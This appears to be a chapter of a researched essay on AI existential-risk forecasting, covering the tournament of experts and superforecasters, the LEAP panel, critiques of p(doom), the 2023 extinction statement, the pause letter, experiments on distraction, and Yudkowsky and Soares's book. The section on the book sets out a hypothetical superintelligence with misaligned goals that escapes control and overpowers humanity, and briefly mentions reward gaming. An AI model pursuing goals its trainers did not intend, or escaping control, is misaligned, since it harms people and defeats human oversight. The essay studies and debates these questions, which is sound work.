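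The experts had worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. The superforecasters mostly knew less about these subjects but had done well at forecasting a year or two ahead. The organisers hoped that the groups would learn from each other and that their forecasts would converge.

### Four months of argument

The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, describes how participants began alone, moved into online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then debated in mixed teams. They revised their forecasts along the way and typically spent dozens of hours on the work. The organisers paid for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

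The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring". Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. There is some evidence that people who are good at this also forecast well over short periods, but it is unknown whether that holds for forecasts that reach to the end of the century.

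| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

"Extinction" here includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The 3 per cent figure comes from the AI experts.

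The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if both sides were weighing evidence methodically, since people who hear each other's reasons should usually move closer together. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no upcoming result could embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

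The second finding shows that these people misjudged what the other participants believed. The first is harder to interpret, because someone who expects the danger to arrive late and suddenly would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extraordinary ones for 2100.

Participants had more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants complained of slow comment threads and hasty notes. Fifty-one per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent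 of the superforecasters.

In the teams' written arguments, sceptics doubted that anything could kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and others saw no reason for a machine to hunt down remote villages that posed no threat to it. Worried forecasters replied that an advanced AI might invent weapons nobody had thought of, or kill people as a side effect of changing the environment for its own purposes. They also expected people to hand AI control of important systems because doing so would be so efficient.

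Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the two groups. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1 per cent, up from the 0.225 per cent that the same people had given for extinction caused by AI. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent, still about six times the superforecasters', though only about two dozen experts answered.

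### How firm the medians are

The experts were not a fair sample of their fields. The organisers advertised for participants on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good and treats existential risk as a major cause. The advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked interested people to start by answering questions about their views on the subject. Of the experts, 42 per cent had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. This probably raised the experts' median, though nobody knows by how much.

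The wording of such a question can matter even more than the choice of people. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds, with different examples. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the same effect might have produced the experts' estimates. An employee replied that experts already had considered views and superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities, so both should be less easily swayed. That explanation is plausible, but the organisers had not tested it. They had also given participants a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5 per cent.

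### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on these questions and found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress.

The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

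| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result was the biggest surprise. The experts had expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. The experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent gets 0.95, where lower is better. Both groups did worse than a forecast of 50 per cent, which would have scored 0.25.

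The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so, like the founders' missed dates, they count as little more than a single result. Had the results been independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

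The experts' advantage also disappears when the other subjects are included. They tended to expect more from new technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

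Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, since many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss an AI forecast merely because it extends a trend. It provides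 little evidence about extending a trend for 75 years, or about whether a test score measures anything that could threaten people.

Early results are also an unfair test for people who expect slow progress, because they can disprove forecasts that were too low before those that were too high. If someone says that AI will not win a gold medal before 2035, an early win proves them wrong at once, while a forecast that it will win by 2030 can't be proven wrong until 2030. This matters less for the three benchmarks, where forecasters predicted the score AI would reach and could miss in either direction. Those forecasts were also too low.

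### What a safe century would prove

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. The accuracy record therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction, whether a sceptic argues that superforecasters have the better record in general or a worried reader argues that the experts have the better record on AI. With only 38 questions, luck has a large influence on anyone's accuracy score, so the study could have missed a weak connection.

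If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that will be little evidence about which group's forecast was better. The superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.38 per cent, will have a lower squared error than the experts, who put it at 3 per cent (about 0.00001 against 0.0009). But survival was almost as likely on the experts' view, so an undecided person's confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

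Reciprocal scoring was meant to provide an answer sooner, and its results favoured the sceptics. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The superforecasters also scored better than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with one another rather than insight into the year 2100.

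A question due in 2030 should be more informative. The experts gave a 9 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1 per cent. If he does, that would support the experts' view of the pace of AI progress, but people who agreed about AGI still disagreed about extinction.

### The case against p(doom) figures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on numbers like these. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reissued it more than two years later because p(doom) had become so prominent in public debate. They object that a number looks like the product of a tested method when it may be only a guess, though they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They see three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic that a number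 is more than a guess.

A forecaster could argue inductively, from past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Tetlock has argued that even events that look unique belong to some reference class. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is much less like any past event. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

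A deductive argument would start from a reliable theory of how the world works. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. Astronomers can calculate similar probabilities for asteroids from physics and past observations. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the societies that would use it.

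The forecast then rests on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting figures as "vague intuitions and fears" behind "a facade of quantification". The tournament shows why a record of correct forecasts, which leads people to trust some forecasters without seeing their reasoning, isn't enough here. It had forecasters with excellent records, but their accuracy gave the organisers no basis for deciding whose view of extinction to believe.

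The argument is strong against anyone who treats 3 per cent as a measurement. Its weakness is that a government has to act on some guess anyway, as Grace said in defence of her surveys. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $10 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance is above 1 per cent, because 0.01 × 0.1 × $10 trillion is $10 billion. It would therefore be justified at the experts' 3 per cent but not at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. A minister who distrusts both figures still has to adopt the rule or reject it, and if she rejects it as too expensive, she is acting as though the chance were below 1 per cent. She would do better to say so, because other people could then challenge her.

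*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, expresses scepticism about the specific numbers in surveys of published AI researchers, but takes seriously that a significant fraction of the field considers something like AGI a realistic near-term possibility. Ezra Karger, who led the analysis of the tournament, has similarly defended its estimates, saying that they might all be wrong but that they let people in a policy debate state how far they disagree with the estimates and why.

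Narayanan and Kapoor answer on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a government owes an explanation to the people a policy burdens and should not limit their freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The median expert's forecast of 3 per cent would not be much of an explanation. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the people and companies that benefit from open models in order to guard against a speculative risk.

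Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different policies. A cheap measure that is worthwhile whether the risk is 0.38 per cent or 3 per cent can be justified without a precise estimate. In the tournament, for example, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks, even though their estimates of extinction from AI differed eightfold. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds for a costly measure that is worthwhile only if the higher figure is right. Supporters of such a measure need an argument about how the catastrophe would happen that other people can examine.

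### A panel that answers again and again

Narayanan supports some AI forecasting. He advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, and calls the effort extremely valuable. Its questions are mostly about capabilities, adoption and economic effects, and the answers to many of them will be known within a few years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers chose experts whom policymakers and business leaders would be most likely to consult. The surveys are due to run for three years, so the organisers can repeat a question and see who changes their mind.

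The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest estimates for AGI, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

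The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80 per cent chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of that, or 40 per cent. On the same assumption they gave a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2065, which places the overall even chance in the late 2050s. Their uncertainty is also wide, with a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

The next survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median forecasts for two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

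| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts think the risk depends heavily on the pace of AI progress. The optimists and pessimists among them agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act. Most of them expect a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

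### Too low again

The panel's first testable forecasts of AI progress have been too low, as the tournament's were. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out below the post that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than the four best earlier models had solved between them, so the improvement was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

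A forecast from spring 2026 did only a little better. The panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

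In 2025 and again in 2026, panel members rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the tournament, the superforecasters had predicted slower progress than the experts on every AI benchmark, but they now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

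The panel has now underestimated AI progress several times, which is a reason to think its 2050 forecast for AGI is more likely to move earlier than later. These errors don't show that the date is too late, because people can underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still be right that most jobs involve more than the tests measure.

### How the press used the panel

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared the panel's first results, which appeared in late 2025, with the claims of company heads. It cited Dario Amodei, who had predicted systems better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027; Elon Musk, who expected AI to be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025; and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term. It reported that the experts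 gave such rapid progress "only a 23% chance".

The survey actually gave panel members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate could still give that answer if they expected about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". So could a forecaster who thought there was a 23 per cent chance that everybody would choose "rapid". The answers do not show which of these the experts had in mind.

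The organisers had themselves described the result as a probability, so Gizmodo was not to blame for the mistake. After critics pointed it out, the organisers corrected the report and the launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The article's broader point still holds after the correction, since the panel's later dates for AGI also fall decades after those of the company heads. But Gizmodo also reported that the same institute's forecasters had expected the olympiad gold medal five to ten years later than it came, which gave readers good reason to find the headline less reassuring.

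## The extinction claim as one sentence and as a book

The tournament's forecasters spent months estimating the probability of extinction from AI. People who wanted the public to take that risk seriously have presented it differently. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a 22-word sentence that gave no probability. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves almost no room for doubt.

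### Twenty-two words

The sentence came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement gives no probability, date, policy or account of how AI might kill everyone. People could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent this century or 90 per cent within ten years. It also doesn't compare the size of the risk from AI with that of the other risks it names. A person can think nuclear war is far more likely than extinction from AI and still want governments to work on both. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war".

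More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, also signed. LeCun, who worked at Meta, did not, and neither did any of Meta's leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists professors from Chinese universities, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired AAAI's sceptical panel of 2009. Horvitz could sign without dropping his doubts, because even an unlikely disaster can be a priority.

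Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and what to do about them. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private, and complained that even AI researchers thought there were only a handful of "doomers".

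The center said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, meaning that everybody would know it and know that the others knew it too. A researcher who is privately afraid may keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues would laugh, and they may keep quiet for the same reason. From a public list of names, they can all learn at once that others are worried, but only if they are willing to sign the same words, and each extra claim would have lost some of them. The center first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. Some employees of AI companies then signed it too.

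### The pause letter

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico letter of 2015, had published a much more specific letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to force the companies to stop if they would not do so quickly. It also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and ways to mark synthetic media.

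| | Pause letter | One-sentence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Danger | "Profound risks to society and humanity", from propaganda to loss of control | Extinction |
| Request | A six-month pause, then regulation | That the risk become a global priority |
| Signatures | 31,810 in the end | More than 350 on the first day |
| Leading AI companies | Few signatures | The heads of three |

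A specific letter gives critics more to object to. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. All four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers.

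No company paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected them to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) claimed that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Both letters came out within months of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it is hard to know how much of that conversation would have happened without the letters.

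### How governments and the press took the sentence

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement online. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that he wanted people to be reassured that the government was "looking very carefully at this". But his ministers had proposed in March to leave AI to existing regulators, and *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government as "keenly light touch". That September, Ursula von der Leyen read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She proposed a global panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change. In November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

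These are signs that heads of government could now discuss extinction from AI without embarrassment, which few would have done in 2015. They are weaker evidence that the sentence changed policy, because Sunak had met the heads of the main AI companies the week before it appeared, and von der Leyen used her speech to support an AI law that the European Commission had already drafted.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that 70 per cent of the 1,001 American voters YouGov surveyed in July 2023 agreed with the sentence. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, about 40 per cent agreed. Agreeing takes no effort, and neither result shows how often people think about the subject unprompted.

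Journalists reported the statement prominently, though some were suspicious. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the statement was a marketing ploy. Roose remarked that researchers who expect disaster "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". His complaint applies fully to the statement, because Hendrycks had left explanations out so that more people would sign.

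### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other researchers most often objected that the statement drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Hanna and Bender made this case in *Scientific American* in August 2023. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and called these the real threat, rather than an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

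*Nature* had taken a similar position in June. Its editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves out other communities.

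Huw Price, a philosopher who had helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought the editors had ignored a basic rule of risk management. The rule, as Price (2024) states it in *Big bang, low bar*, is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species.

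Even the median estimate from the tournament's superforecasters, 0.38 per cent, was tens of thousands of times above that limit. A critic who thinks such figures are only guesses can reject the comparison, but would still need good grounds for believing that the risk is tiny. Price is therefore right that *Nature* needed a much stronger argument to set the danger aside. But his rule does not address the editors' point about the arms race. Talk of powerful machines could make governments race for them even if the danger is real, and people who believe in the danger have the most reason to worry about such a race.

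Other writers denied that people had to choose between addressing the risk of extinction and addressing AI's present harms. Hendrycks said that regulators could also manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wanted people to discuss both.

### Three experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024: the first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

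Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

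The table shows how much reading the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. If the distraction claim were right, the last three rows should be negative.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
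| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

"Could be chance" means that the result was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance.

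Only one result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, did not reproduce this result. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be surprising. Participants in the second experiment rated a single statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, and this difference might matter.

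In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which a reader has a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. They do not test the version that Hanna and Bender care about most. A participant can rate two risks highly without choosing between them, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. The study did not test the people who set those priorities. Participants also saw only five headlines, far fewer than in years of news coverage, and gave their ratings immediately afterwards. Some of the experiments also asked about petitions and AI policy, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the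 ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Some supporters dropped that qualification. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Bender was not persuaded, and in May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

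Participants in the study also believed in the nearer harms more readily than in extinction, whatever they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in the story that concerns them personally. They report that worry about AI rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction competes poorly for the public's attention, which weakens both the critics' claim that it distracts from nearer harms and the case for campaigning on it.

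### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares, who is now president of MIRI, took the opposite approach to Hendrycks. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains how they think extinction would happen and what governments should do to prevent it. Their argument has five steps.

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They train it, adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they cannot read its goals from the numbers.
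2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks gives it goals, but these may differ from the ones its trainers had in mind. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep people alive. It could use the same matter and energy for something else, and people might try to stop it.
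4. In a conflict with people, it would win.
5. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with a machine that could defeat humanity would leave nobody to learn from it.

The book concludes that no one should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that countries should agree to a ban and enforce it. It makes the risk claim and the alignment claim in their strongest forms, but it does not say when someone could build a superintelligence and hardly depends on any forecast of how fast AI will progress.

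The first step is fairly uncontroversial, and the boat that circled in a lagoon for points is a small example of what can go wrong in the second. The step from "different goals" to "no reason to keep people alive" is harder to defend. At the Harvard event described below, the physicist Greg Kestin suggested that language models might be easier to align than earlier designs, because they learn from human writing and may be better at interpreting what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a machine may understand human values without sharing them, as Russell had argued against Brooks. That answer shows that Kestin's hope could fail, but for the claim in their title to be true, it must fail.

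The last step depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If systems improve gradually, engineers will see smaller failures first and can learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the lessons would carry over, since a method that works on a machine too weak to escape may fail on one strong enough to do so. Evidence from present systems can make their view more or less plausible, but it cannot settle whether they are right.

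### Sales, praise and hostile reviews

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached *The New York Times* best-seller list of 5 October 2025, according to its Wikipedia article, and its American publisher says *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it among the year's best books. A place on a best-seller list shows that a book sold quickly compared with others that week, but it is little evidence of how many readers accepted the argument.

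Bart Selman, Horvitz's co-chair on the 2009 panel, called the book "essential reading" for policymakers and researchers, according to Yudkowsky and Soares's site for it. Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade, and the actor Stephen Fry praised it as a "loud trumpet call", according to the British publisher. Selman's praise is the most significant because he had once found such warnings "too alarmist", though he could recommend the book without thinking its conclusion nearly certain.

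Newspaper critics disagreed sharply. David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought that anyone who cares about the future has a responsibility to read it. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual and said reading it was like being stuck in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. Wikipedia quotes both reviews. Marche's comparisons are about the book's tone and his impression of its authors, not about whether its argument is sound. The reviewer for Transformer, a publication about AI, called the book "a chore to read" but thought it should be a wake-up call.

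In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025), who teaches management in Tunis, examines each step of the argument, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. That is the right way to test it, but he describes Yudkowsky and Soares's book, together with the scenario *AI 2027*, as asserting that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete "within the next decade". Yudkowsky and Soares set no such deadline, so evidence that superintelligence is far away would count against the scenario's dates but not against the book's conditional claim.

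Kraus (2025) raises a different objection, about certainty, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. An unsettled question does not refute an argument, but it does limit how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. If a reader thinks each of the five steps is 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 59 per cent likely (0.9⁵). To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, the reader would need to be about 99 per cent sure of every step.

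Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that survival also requires several things to go right, and that those are the things to count. Which count is fairer depends on whether safety or disaster follows if nobody does anything special, and much of the disagreement is about that. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because a reader who settles on 59 per cent has rejected the title's claim but still has ample reason to want superintelligence stopped.

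### Candour and moderation

People who share the worry also disagree about whether such a book helps. Scott Alexander describes the dispute in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Incrementalists think a cautious approach keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case clearly. Alexander observes that each side sincerely holds its position and also, "coincidentally", thinks its own message is better public relations.

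The case for bluntness is that listeners may take a mild statement to mean that the speaker is only mildly worried. If a scientist thinks AI will probably kill everyone but says only that the risk should be a priority, a minister will reasonably conclude that it is one priority among many, and may fund an institute when the scientist wanted a ban. The heads of three companies signed the 2023 sentence and went on building more powerful systems, which shows how little it committed them to. Someone who expects to have only a few more years to act has little time to correct a misunderstanding.

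Moderates worry that a minister who is told catastrophe is nearly certain will ask other experts and hear that most of them give it a much lower probability. She may then distrust everything else the speaker has told her, including the parts that were right. Yudkowsky had also declared, in a post dated 1 April 2022 and titled "death with dignity", that humanity was not going to solve alignment. Such statements make it easy for people who have not read the arguments to treat him as a prophet of doom.

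Both sides confuse candour, which is saying what one believes, with certainty, which is believing it very strongly. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance is candid when she says so, and would mislead people if she used the book's title to state her view. Only people who privately believe something worse than they say can fairly be accused of softening their message. Hendrycks thought in 2023 that there were many such people, though the ones he described were saying nothing.

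There is little evidence about which approach works better. Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a best-seller but also drew a comparison to Scientology. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute combined the two approaches in a short statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement has gathered 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. This suggests that a blunt demand need not put people off, but the statement came more than two years after the letter, when far more people had used AI.

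### Crying wolf

Strong warnings may also lead people to stop listening if nothing happens. At a conference in December 2024, Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would be the end of the world.

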